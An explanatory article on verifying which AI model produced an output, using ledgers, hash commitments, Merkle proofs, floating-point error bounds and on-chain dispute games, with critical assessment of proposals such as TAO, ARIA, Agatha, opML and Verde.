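# Distributed ledgers and interval arithmetic for auditing AI computations

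## What does it mean to audit an AI computation?

In an audit of an AI computation, someone who did not run it checks which model ran, on which input, and with what output. Companies mostly run large models on servers they control, and people outside see only the answers. Some proposals for auditing these computations use a distributed ledger, a shared record that several parties keep so that no one of them can secretly change it. Others calculate limits on how much rounding can change the result of a computation run as claimed, for instance with interval arithmetic, and a few do both.

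Suppose a regulator tests a language model before release, and the model passes. Six months later, a customer asks the deployed service whether she can take two medicines together, gets a bad answer and complains. The regulator wants to know whether the model that answered her is the one it tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem.

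The two models could differ for ordinary commercial reasons. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers who might save money by using a smaller model or a quantized copy (one that stores its numbers with fewer bits), or who might reroute requests to another version when demand is high. Reading the answers may not reveal the swap. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantized copies, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what random guessing would achieve. Tests that use the model's token probabilities do better, but not every provider makes those probabilities available.

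The *prover* is the party that ran the computation and makes a claim about it, here the provider. The *verifier* is the party that checks the claim, here the regulator. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies the same terms to a higher-stakes case, in which rival countries have agreed to restrain AI development but do not trust each other to comply.

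### Three different claims

The regulator's question bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- **The record is unaltered.** The log entry that the regulator reads today is the entry that the provider wrote on the day.
- **The computation was as stated.** The model in the entry, applied to the customer's question, really does produce the answer in the entry.
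- **The model behaves acceptably.** It does not give people dangerous advice about medicines.

A provider can write a false log entry and preserve it unaltered. It can also run exactly the model it promised and still give bad advice. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design that lets anyone holding the log entry check that the hardware's signature is valid, the approved model and instructions were in place, the output is unmodified, the evaluated file is the one the applicant submitted, and the timestamp is genuine. An unfair grant evaluation could still pass all five checks.

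Evidence about behavior has to come from another source, in this case the regulator's own test. But the test result applies to the customer only if her answer came from the same system the regulator tested, and that system includes more than one file of weights. Reuel and colleagues point out that a deployed service consists of several models and components, including filters on inputs and outputs, and that these keep changing. A regulator who checks only the main model could miss the removal of the filter that made it safe.

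### Tools for fixing a claim in place

A *hash function* turns data of nearly any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is one letter or an entire model. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), the US federal specification, describes finding two messages with the same digest as computationally infeasible. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) estimates that it would take about 2^128 attempts on average. Digests also don't reveal whether two inputs were similar. In an example from the same report, the digest of the character "1" begins with 6b86b273 and the digest of "2" begins with d4735e3a.

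A *digital signature* ties data to whoever signed it. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes data the committer may reveal later. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be binding, so that the committer cannot later reveal different data that matches the same value, and hiding, so that the value leaks nothing about the data. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme for language models, the provider commits to its model by publishing a hash. A bare hash is too weak for data that people could guess, such as a customer's short question, because an outsider could hash the likely questions and look for a match. The committer prevents this by hashing the data together with a random number.

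*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to a model and a regulator signs the commitment. Before signing, the regulator checks that the model meets the requirement and that the commitment belongs to that model. A customer can later verify the signature, but it shows only that the regulator approved the committed model, so the scheme separately supplies proof that her answer came from that model.

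A *Merkle tree* extends a commitment to many records. The builder hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root, and a short list of neighboring hashes is enough to show that a given record is in the tree.

A *distributed ledger* is an append-only record that several parties keep copies of. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, participants add records in blocks. Each block contains the hash of the previous block, so editing an old block breaks its link to the next one. *Consensus* is how participants agree on the next block. In some networks they compete using computing power, and in others a known group takes turns.

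Yaga and colleagues call such ledgers "tamper evident and tamper resistant" rather than "immutable", the more common description, because blocks can be replaced. An attacker with most of a public network's computing resources can replace recent blocks, and the consortium behind a private network can replace as many as it likes. They also describe a more basic limit, the "oracle problem". A ledger holds whatever people and sensors put into it, and there may be no way to determine from the ledger whether an input matches events in the world. An entry that names the tested model therefore shows that the provider named that model, but doesn't establish that the provider ran it.

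### What a neural network computes

To go further, the verifier needs an exact description of the computation. This is fairly easy to give for a neural network, which is a graph of *operators*. Each operator performs one standard calculation on arrays of numbers and passes the result along. Matrix multiplication multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model serves customers. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one by subtracting the largest score from every score, taking exponentials, and dividing each by their total. A language model runs through its graph for each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and each pass ends with a score for every possible next token.

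*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a verification system that combines a ledger with error bounds, builds directly on this description. The model's owner makes one Merkle tree from the weights and another from the operators and their connections. For each answer, the provider posts a SHA-256 hash that covers the roots of both trees, the input, the output, and some notes on the hardware and software.

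With exact arithmetic and no random choice of tokens, the check would be simple. The regulator would run the same graph on the same question, hash the output and compare the hashes.

### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store most of a network's numbers in *floating-point* form, a binary version of scientific notation with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but just above that only every second one. After each addition, the chip rounds the result to a number the format can represent, so its arithmetic is not exact.

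Take 2^24 and add 1 to it twice:

(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

2^24 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the top line, the first addition should give 16,777,217, which the format lacks. That number is exactly halfway between the two nearest numbers the format can represent, and the usual rule for ties (choose the one whose last binary digit is zero) rounds it down to 16,777,216. The same thing happens in the next addition, so both ones are lost. The bottom line adds the ones together first, so its total is 16,777,218, which the format can represent. The two results differ even though the lines add the same numbers and neither contains a mistake.

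The two results differ by about one part in eight million. In the chip's memory, only the last of their 32 bits differs, but their hashes are no more similar than the hashes of "1" and "2".

Coarser formats make this worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 32-bit sums with sums in BF16, a 16-bit format popular for AI. BF16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so the example above works with a number as small as 256. Programmers reduce the differences by keeping running totals in 32 bits, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes, but this doesn't eliminate them.

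### Why two honest runs can differ

This matters to an auditor because machines don't all add in the same order. Matrix multiplication in a large model involves sums of thousands of products. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum into groups, totals the groups in parallel and then combines the totals. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's standard library chooses among many routines with different groupings, depending on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

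The shape, oddly enough, depends on other customers. Providers process several requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) attributes much of the variation in language models to the changing size of these batches. The last digits behind one customer's answer can depend on how many strangers were using the service at that moment. (Apparently only on how many: in Cankaya's experiments the content of the other requests never made a difference.)

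Results also depend on hardware and software versions. The units that multiply matrices on NVIDIA chips add numbers in an order fixed in the hardware, and that order differs between chip generations. These units also cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which departs from the arithmetic standard that Yao and colleagues assume. Cankaya measured differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values between two versions of NVIDIA's software, much larger than a change in the last digit.

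In *atomic additions*, parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on factors like memory delays and the chip's temperature, so it can change from one run to the next on the same machine.

Yao and colleagues treat the variation in results as intrinsic to GPUs. Cankaya argues that most of it only looks random, and has fairly direct evidence. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some models in compressed integer formats whose routines used atomic additions. For one of these, Qwen 3 8B, a different routine removed the variation.

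This is a single-author preprint on one manufacturer's chips, and it leaves out training, where atomic additions can occur at several points. If the finding holds more widely, tolerating rounding differences is partly a choice. A regulator could require the provider to record its whole set-up, including the batch size at every step, and then demand an exact match. The regulator would need the same kind of chip, or software that imitates it. Cankaya wrote such software and reproduced the intermediate values of a small model exactly, but this took painstaking work on details that NVIDIA does not fully document. If the provider cannot supply that information or the verifier cannot use it, the audit must still allow for some rounding differences.

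Rounding differences are usually invisible to the customer, but sometimes they change the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny change can reverse the order of two candidate tokens that are almost tied, after which the rest of the text diverges because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Two honest runs can therefore produce different paragraphs. A verifier can avoid this problem by feeding the model the recorded answer one token at a time and comparing the scores at each step, which is how Cankaya kept runs comparable.

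### Where the ledger and the error bound meet

Suppose a regulator reruns a customer's question on its own chips and gets a hash that differs from the one on the ledger. The provider may have run the approved model, with rounding differences changing the hash, or it may have run a quantized copy. The regulator can't tell which from the hashes, because they don't show how far apart the two results are.

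So the regulator asks the provider for the underlying numbers, which must hash to the value on the ledger, and compares them with its own. It uses an error bound to decide whether they are close enough. An *interval* is the set of all numbers from a lower bound to an upper bound. In one of their checks, Yao and colleagues put an interval around an operator's result and treat a claimed value outside it as fraud. If the regulator computes 16,777,216 and allows a deviation of 4, it accepts a claim of 16,777,218 and rejects a claim of 16,780,000.

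The audit needs both a ledger and an error bound. If the provider didn't have to commit to a result on the ledger, it could wait for the regulator's result and then claim something close to it. The regulator also needs the error bound, because otherwise it could prove what the provider had claimed but couldn't tell whether a mismatch was innocent.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the size of the tolerance. Honest providers will fail the check if it is too tight, while a dishonest one can exploit it if it is too loose. Cankaya mentions that hidden messages in the output and unreported extra computation might go undetected this way. The provider also should not be able to choose the tolerance after a complaint arrives. In TAO, the model's owner measures how much each operator's results normally vary across several GPUs, sets thresholds from those measurements, and commits to them together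 with the weights before the first customer request.

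## How are AI computations recorded on a ledger, and what does the record prove?

In TAO, the provider posts a hash to the ledger for every answer. In most other recording schemes, the provider keeps the records on its own machines and posts only one hash to the ledger for a whole batch.

### From one answer to a published root

To record the answer about the two medicines, the provider writes down what an auditor might need, such as the model, the question, the answer and the time. The list is longer for AI agents, which act by running commands or editing files. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) store eight kinds of information about each action, including what the model proposed, any human approval, the command that ran and what it changed. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

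The record then needs a *canonical form*, meaning one agreed way to turn it into bytes. Many programs treat {"a":1,"b":2} and {"b":2,"a":1} as the same record, but their hashes differ. *Auditable Real-time Inference Architecture (ARIA)* (Palencia Osorio, 2026) therefore sorts the fields alphabetically, removes spaces and prescribes one way to write each number.

The choice of fields to hash also matters. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, logged the training of small neural networks and found that two runs with identical updates could have different hashes, because an early version of the hash covered a counter and a label that played no part in the training.

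Next, the provider hashes the record. Many schemes also copy each record's hash into the next record, which makes a *hash chain* like the chain of blocks in a blockchain. After some number of records the provider builds a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues link the batches as well. If M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, they publish

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each published value depends on the one before it, so the provider can't drop a whole batch without breaking a link.

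Months later, the regulator asks for the record. The provider sends it with a few neighboring hashes, called an *inclusion proof*. Suppose the batch has four records, A to D, and the regulator wants C. She hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D, and hashes again. Then she joins that hash to the combined hash of A and B and hashes once more. If C is the original record, the result is the root.

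The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Twenty levels are enough for 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one hash, or 32 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a design for logging agents' actions, cites a proof size of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. That is more than the 864 bytes needed for the 27 hashes alone, but still easy to send.

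The ledger entry stays the same small size however many records it covers, but the provider's own store grows as records are added. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes this growth in a similar design for training pipelines.

When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, several of these schemes duplicate the last one, so a batch of A, B and C has the same root as a batch of A, B, C and C. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by signing the number of records along with the root and checking each proof against that number.

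### What existing proposals store

*Verifiable Compute* is a commercial system that the company EQTY Lab announced with Intel and NVIDIA in December 2024. It runs AI workloads inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that signs a statement about the code it ran. Software gathers these signed statements into a manifest and anchors it on Hedera, a public ledger with a council of large companies behind it. (To *anchor* a record is to publish a hash of it, or of its batch, on some outside system.)

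Hedera (2024) describes one benefit of the timestamp. If researchers later find a flaw in the chip, a verifier can still trust statements that date from before the discovery. This assumes that no attacker knew about the flaw before the public did.

The evidence for the system's performance comes from the companies that sell it. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk on behalf of EQTY Lab, Morrison demonstrated the system on a brain-imaging model called MindEye 2 and put its overhead at 10% of the computing. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) claims performance 400,000 times better than "conventional cryptographic methods" but doesn't name them. EQTY Lab (2026) says that a related product, which monitors agents from a separate processor, works at "near-zero cost". None of these sources describes a measurement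 that an outsider could repeat.

ARIA, also known as BRC-122, is a public specification for BSV, a blockchain descended from Bitcoin. The provider publishes one transaction before a batch of answers and another after it. The opening transaction contains a hash of every model file the provider will use in the batch, plus a hash of the system's settings. The closing transaction contains the Merkle root of the batch's records, the number of records, and a pointer to the opening transaction. The provider keeps the records, each of which contains hashes of the input and output instead of the text.

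*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) is a small software library for tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. An auditor might use it to check a revenue figure that an AI system helped produce. Each event in the log (a source document, a model output, a human sign-off) links to the earlier events it relied on, and the reviewer follows these links backward. The library protects the events with a hash chain in a single file instead of a blockchain.

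Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proposes making every log entry the same size so that its length doesn't reveal what happened. In a clinical trial, for example, an unusually long entry might mean that a patient had a scan. Each entry contains a signature and the same number of fixed-length hashes. Kao suggests 8 to 12 hashes, and twelve 32-byte hashes take 384 bytes. The whole archive can still be large, because a verifier needs the original event to recompute the hashes, so somebody has to store it.

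| Proposal | Who tested it | On what | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Compute | EQTY Lab | Demonstration on one model pipeline | Costs 10% of the computing, by the speaker's account |
| ARIA | No test in the specification | Worked examples for programmers only | A price estimate |
| AuditWeave | Nakrani | 2,000 altered logs, on one processor core | Detected every alteration; 22 microseconds per event |
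| Constant-size evidence | Kao | Up to a million synthetic events | 28 microseconds per event on one core |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Synthetic agent workloads and real traces from a coding agent | Detected every alteration; 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |

The speeds are encouraging, since a language model usually takes far longer than 48 microseconds to answer. Nakrani says that detection follows from the way a hash chain works, so the trials with perfect detection rates only check that the code does what it should. They didn't include an attacker who changes a record and then recomputes every later hash, which AuditWeave on its own would miss. The obvious defense is to anchor the latest hash somewhere outside the attacker's control, but Nakrani leaves this to future work.

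Self-reported figures in this field warrant some caution. Beshane's paper describes a rebuild of an earlier system and acknowledges that the released software didn't reproduce the performance reported in the first paper.

### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose a record passes the regulator's check and the matching root went onto the ledger at noon on March 3. If the hash function is sound and nobody has rewritten the ledger, she has established that this data existed by noon on March 3 and has not changed since.

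The guarantee covers the data, and the date shows only the latest time the record could have been written. A provider that anchors a record at noon could have written it a second earlier or a year earlier. The provider can also still deny that the record is accurate or complete, although *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* says that anchoring turns logs into "evidence that cannot be denied".

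ARIA's opening transaction also sets an earliest possible date, but only for the closing transaction, which points back to it. Palencia Osorio says the opening timestamp limits how early the model could have run. However, none of the fields required in an individual record depend on anything the provider couldn't have known before opening the batch, so a provider could run the model on Monday, open a batch on Tuesday and put Monday's answers in it.

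The specification also overstates what the opening transaction proves about the model. It treats any claim that the provider used a different model as "verifiably false" once the hash is on the blockchain. But ARIA's checks would all pass if the provider ran a quantized copy and named the full model in every record. The transaction does prevent the provider from later changing which model it said it would use. That has some value for a regulator, because the provider can't wait for a complaint and then name the most convenient model.

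Liu makes a similar argument about training and backs it with a system that goes further than most. Liu trained eight small networks on each of two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. A hash chain covered every step. A separate program then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator and checked that each result matched bit for bit.

Liu concludes that an intact chain and an exact replay do not prove that the claimed training procedure produced the record, or that whoever kept the log was honest. The replay reproduces only the simulator's responses to the actions. Reproducing the learning would require the network's changing weights, the calculations that updated them and the random numbers used along the way. Someone could in principle choose the actions by hand, run them through the simulator once and present the log as a training run,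 and the replay would still match.

Intact logs also provide little information about behavior. In one of Liu's comparisons, simple rules extracted from the networks' logs overlapped heavily, but the networks' actions in new situations matched 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

### When the data is false from the start

The oracle problem applies to these schemes too. AuditWeave assumes honest recording, and Beshane's system accepts whatever model name, user name and time the calling software supplies. An attacker who takes over the recording computer can also record false entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system then protects only the history from before the break-in, and that nothing can guarantee new entries are accurate. If the provider anchors once an hour, the attacker can also rewrite up to an hour of unanchored history, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

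One remedy, used in Verifiable Compute, is to have the chip rather than the provider sign the statement about what ran. The verifier then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the provider's staff. She also has to know which code the approved measurement corresponds to, because a genuine signature doesn't show that the right program ran.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes dividing the job among several authorities. For example, before an AI agent can prescribe a controlled drug, it must collect signed statements from the patient-records system, a service that checks drug interactions, and the body that licenses prescribers. Each signature covers a random identifier for that prescription and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an earlier clearance. A separate hub checks the signatures against fixed rules before letting the prescription through.

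This makes it much harder for one dishonest party to invent the whole record. It assumes that the authorities are independent, keep their keys safe, and are right. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that the hub can check that the interaction service signed the statement, but not that the drugs are safe together. The approach works best for facts that some outside body already knows. No outside body knows which weights a provider loaded into its chips, so that claim still needs trusted hardware or a recomputation. A ledger can also organize disputes over a recomputation.

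### When runs are missing

*Coverage* means that every computation that should be in the log is there. A Merkle proof shows that a record is in the log, but there is no corresponding proof that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Hedera, describing a project with Accenture, promises proofs "for all agent and human-supervised actions", but anchoring cannot show that every action was recorded. ARIA's published record count cannot show this either, because it covers only the records that the provider chose to include.

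Beshane offers a partial remedy. The system decides whether a request is allowed, gives the decision the next number in a sequence, saves it and returns a signed receipt. A customer who keeps her receipt can later demand the matching record and its inclusion proof, and the provider can't easily claim that the request never happened. A gap in the numbers also reveals a deleted record.

There's a price for making such a receipt dependable. If the system replies before it has saved the record to disk, a crash can erase the evidence after the customer has her answer. Beshane measured the cost of waiting on an Apple M4 Pro. With records still in temporary memory, the system handled about 27,000 requests per second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk each time, it handled about 240, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. For a chatbot that takes seconds to answer, 16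 milliseconds is nothing, but the limit of 240 requests per second would be a real problem for a large service. (Adding more threads didn't raise it, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order.)

The remedy assumes that the request went through the recording software and that someone outside the provider holds a receipt. If the provider runs a second, unrecorded server, the sequence shows no gap. A customer with a complaint could plausibly hold a receipt, but there is no customer when a developer trains a model or runs it internally. For a regulator worried about secret training runs, this is probably the most serious limitation of the approach, and the remedies are mostly physical, such as checks on chips and power use.

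### When different people see different logs

A provider could give the regulator and the customer conflicting logs, which cryptographers call *equivocation*. For the same question about medicines, the regulator's log could list the approved model and the customer's a different one. Each log would still pass a check on its own, because its hash chain is intact.

Kao's proof of "non-equivocation" covers less than the term suggests. It shows that two different sequences of records can't end in the same final hash unless someone breaks the hash function. A dishonest provider can still show one final hash to the regulator and a different one to the customer, hoping they never compare the two.

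The traditional remedy is a *transparency log*, an append-only log that one operator runs and outsiders monitor. Such logs are modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let browsers recognize genuine websites. The operator signs each new root and, on request, supplies a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes which shows that the log behind an older root is the beginning of the log behind a newer one. A reader who saved last month's root can use this proof to check that nobody has rewritten the earlier records.

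*Right to History* says that consistency proofs guarantee that a log has not forked, but they do so only between roots that somebody compares. If the regulator and the customer have each followed a different log from the start, both will always receive valid consistency proofs. Such logs therefore need *witnesses*, outside parties who track the roots and make sure that everyone sees the same ones. This works if readers accept only roots that witnesses have confirmed and the witnesses don't all collude with the operator.

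Anyone who reads a distributed ledger sees the same roots, provided the consensus holds. But readers also need to know where on the ledger to look, because the provider could anchor two logs from two accounts and tell each person about only one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have the provider name its official account in advance, for instance in a signed document. If two roots for the same batch appear under that account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The rule is sensible, but it works only if everyone gets the same document. Otherwise, the provider could name one account to the regulator and another to the customer, and show them different roots for the same batch.

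### When someone steals or misuses a key

Signatures show who wrote a record only as long as the right person controls the key, because a thief can use it to sign new records that look genuine. An anchor limits the damage, because the thief can't add a forged record to a batch whose root is already on the ledger. Palencia Osorio expects auditors to notice fraudulent new batches by monitoring the history, which assumes that they are watching and can tell a fraudulent batch from a normal one.

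After a key is stolen, people need to learn that it is no longer valid and when it stopped being valid. If anyone can work out when the theft happened, the ledger's timestamps let a verifier keep trusting signatures that the provider anchored before then. Beshane's prototype has no procedure for canceling a key. Kao's proofs don't cover an attacker who obtains the key while the system is running, but Kao mentions *forward security* as a possible extension. In a forward-secure scheme, the signer regularly moves to a new key and destroys the old one, so a thief who gets the current key can't forge signatures from earlier periods.

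Keeping the key in hardware makes it harder to steal. In EQTY Lab's newer product, the key is stored on a processor that the agent's software can't reach. This protects the key from a rogue agent or a hacker, if the processor is as well isolated as the company says.

However, none of these measures will stop a provider that controls its own key from signing false records. The signature does link a false record to the provider, which may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to protect, but perhaps not a state that has secretly decided to break a treaty.

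### Is a distributed ledger better than a transparency log?

Bindschaedler and colleagues make the best case for a ledger. They compare five ways to anchor a record and conclude that a public blockchain is the only one that doesn't require the disputing parties to have agreed beforehand on whose infrastructure to trust. Suppose that one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent, something goes wrong, and the companies disagree about who authorized what. If neither trusts the other's servers and they never chose a neutral party to keep the log, they can still check the roots on the blockchain. The roots also remain available if one of the companies goes bankrupt.

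They don't recommend a distributed ledger for every case. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. When two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* likewise recommends a log like Certificate Transparency for a public agency's records.

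The case for a ledger depends on more prior agreement than it first appears. The companies must know each other's official accounts. They must also agree on how to keep the records and hand them over, because the ledger stores only hashes. If a provider falsely claims to have lost an embarrassing record, the other side has a root hash but no record to check against it.

For the regulator in the medicine example, a ledger seems to add very little. The law could name a transparency log and its witnesses instead. If only the regulator needs convincing, the provider could send her the root every evening, and she would have a copy that the provider can't change. Outside anchoring matters when customers or courts must also check the records and may not trust the regulator. A ledger is more attractive for rival countries, which may not be able to agree on who should run a log. They would still need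 to find a ledger that neither could control.

A ledger also depends on assumptions about who is honest. Consensus protocols for a known group traditionally work only if fewer than a third of its members misbehave. To guard against replaced blocks, ARIA tells verifiers of high-stakes records to wait until at least six blocks have confirmed a transaction. Hedera's 2024 announcement calls its record immutable without saying how many participants would have to collude to change it. Some of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum rely on a single operator to order transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this operator could delay an anchor but couldn't undo an old one.

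In practice, a private ledger kept by a few known members can be very similar to a log whose witnesses are its own users. *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection* (Santin, Skarbovsky et al., 2022) describes one for institutions such as banks that want to improve their fraud detection together without sharing customer data. Each institution publishes its intermediate results to the others after every round of training.

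### Cost, confidentiality and deletion

Batching keeps ledger fees low. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the fees for 100 transactions on a test network and estimated that recording 100,000 events, with one anchor for every 100, would cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per anchor. At that price, a provider that anchored once a minute would pay about $1,200 a year, regardless of how many customers it had. Larger batches cost less, but they leave more records unanchored at any moment.

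ARIA's published cost estimate is too low. It gives about $2.10 a year for a system that starts a new batch every 1.5 seconds, at $0.0001 per transaction. Such a system starts about 21 million batches a year, so even one transaction per batch would cost about $2,100, and ARIA requires two. The cost is therefore at least a thousand times the published estimate, though most companies could still afford it.

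Publishing only hashes keeps the text of questions and answers off the ledger, but the transactions can still reveal information about the provider's business. For example, ARIA's closing transaction includes the number of records in the batch, so a competitor could track the provider's traffic almost second by second.

The auditor needs to see some records without seeing all of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key. They compute the record keys from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. The provider can give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand, and she can't work out the others. This protection depends on the provider's cooperation, because if a court forces it to hand over the batch key, whoever receives that key can read the whole batch.

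Providers may also remove personal information before they hash a question, as ARIA requires. This protects the customer but can weaken the audit, because the hash then covers an edited version of the question and the provider decides what counts as personal. If a customer asks about medicines, the personal details, such as her age and other prescriptions, may be what made the answer dangerous.

European data protection law often gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but nobody can erase an entry from an append-only ledger such as a blockchain. Providers therefore usually store personal data elsewhere and put only a hash of it on the ledger. They can then delete the data, though the hash remains. If the provider added a random number to the data before hashing and deletes that number too, nobody can test guesses about the data against the remaining hash.

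In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, a provider can't erase a record just by destroying its encryption key, because it can compute the key again from the master secret. It would have to delete every copy of the encrypted record. An auditor who later finds the hash without its record can't tell from the hash whether the provider deleted the record at a customer's request or to hide a bad answer. The provider would need to keep separate evidence of the request, and that evidence may itself contain personal data.

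## How can a ledger settle a dispute about whether a computation was done correctly?

Many ledgers can run small programs, called *smart contracts*, that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A contract can't rerun a large model, because every computer in the network has to repeat the contract's work. *Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimated that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers on Ethereum, a public ledger, would take over 3 billion units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work. A block could hold 15 million units at the time, so the multiplication would fill 200 blocks, while a cheap laptop could do it in 0.39 seconds.

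A contract can still act as a judge if the two sides first narrow their disagreement to a single small step.

### Accept first, check if challenged

*Optimistic verification* means accepting a result unless someone challenges it within a set time. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, describe a typical version. Applied to the question about two medicines, it would work like this:

1. The provider locks a deposit in the contract, answers the customer, and posts a commitment to the result.
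2. A challenge period begins. Anyone who has the model and the question can rerun the computation.
3. A challenger who gets a different result locks a deposit too and starts a *dispute game*, which narrows the disagreement to one step.
4. The contract runs that step. The loser forfeits its deposit, and the winner receives a reward.
5. If nobody challenges the result in time, it stands.

The ledger does almost no work when everyone is honest. In Agatha, an undisputed result uses about as much gas as 3 ordinary payments, and a dispute that reaches the contract uses about as much as 86. Running the same kind of model entirely on Ethereum would use as much gas as 4.3 million payments.

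The main drawback is delay. *Fortytwo* (2025), which proposes a competing scheme, puts the typical challenge period at seven days and describes this as too long for most applications. The customer may have taken both medicines by then, so the scheme can penalize a false result but can't protect her from it. The delay matters much less to a regulator investigating a six-month-old complaint.

The challenger also needs the model's weights and the question put to the model. Zheng et al. and Conway et al. assume that every verifier has both, and TAO mainly targets models whose weights are public. If the model is proprietary and the question is about someone's health, the regulator may be the only outsider who can bring a challenge.

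### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Suppose the model has 4,096 operators, in an order that both sides accept. The provider and the challenger start from the same weights and question but finish with different results, so their calculations must diverge somewhere. The contract requires each side to submit a hash of its intermediate results after operator 2,048. If the hashes match, the divergence is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. Either way, 2,048 operators remain. Twelve such halvings narrow the dispute to a single operator, because 2^12 = 4,096.

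Suppose the provider's false step is operator 1,000. The two sides' hashes differ after operator 2,048, differ after 1,024, and match after 512, which leaves operators 513 to 1,024. Nine more rounds leave only operator 1,000. Both sides agree on its input but disagree on its output, so at least one of them is wrong.

Lying during the search doesn't help the provider. If it pretends to agree with the challenger about the results after operator 2,048, it now has a correct midpoint and a false final result, so the second half must contain a false step, which the search finds. Silence doesn't help either, because a party that misses a deadline loses.

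A single operator can be far too much work for a contract to check, so the search continues inside the disputed operator. VGG16, an image classifier that Zheng and colleagues tested, has only 186 operators but 30 billion basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Repeated halving would narrow 30 billion steps to one in 35 rounds. Agatha needs fewer rounds because it splits the remaining steps into 32 parts at a time.

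### From refereed delegation to Verde

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method for ordinary computer programs, before it was used on neural networks, and called it *refereed delegation*. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverge and reruns only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the client gets the correct result as long as any one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would require most of them to be honest.

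Blockchain developers adopted the idea, but their systems ran the disputed program on a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a very simple computer. Such machines typically performed one operation at a time and had no floating-point arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues estimated that these machines would slow neural networks down by a factor of 620 on average.

Agatha's contribution was to search the network's own graph instead, so the provider could run the model on ordinary fast software. Zheng and colleagues tested three image classifiers on a 24-core cloud machine without a GPU. Their version was 3.0% slower on average than the standard software, including the time to hash the output. The largest model was 133 MB, far smaller than a current language model. The contract ran on a simulated copy of Ethereum.

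Conway and colleagues reintroduced the virtual machine, but only for the end of the dispute. In opML, the parties first search the graph at full speed for the operator they disagree on, then translate only that operator into the virtual machine's instructions. The contract can therefore settle disputes about any kind of program, including the text processing around a model. The virtual machine can address only 4 GB of memory, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model they used took about 26 GB, so the virtual machine loads each piece of data only when needed. They report that the model runs on an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory. The paper has no benchmarks, and its claims about the speed of disputes are based on analysis.

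Verde extends the method to training in much more detail. A training run is a long series of steps that each change the weights. Hashing the weights after every step would be slow, so the providers save only occasional checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each hash took about 15 seconds on the processor that Arun and colleagues used.

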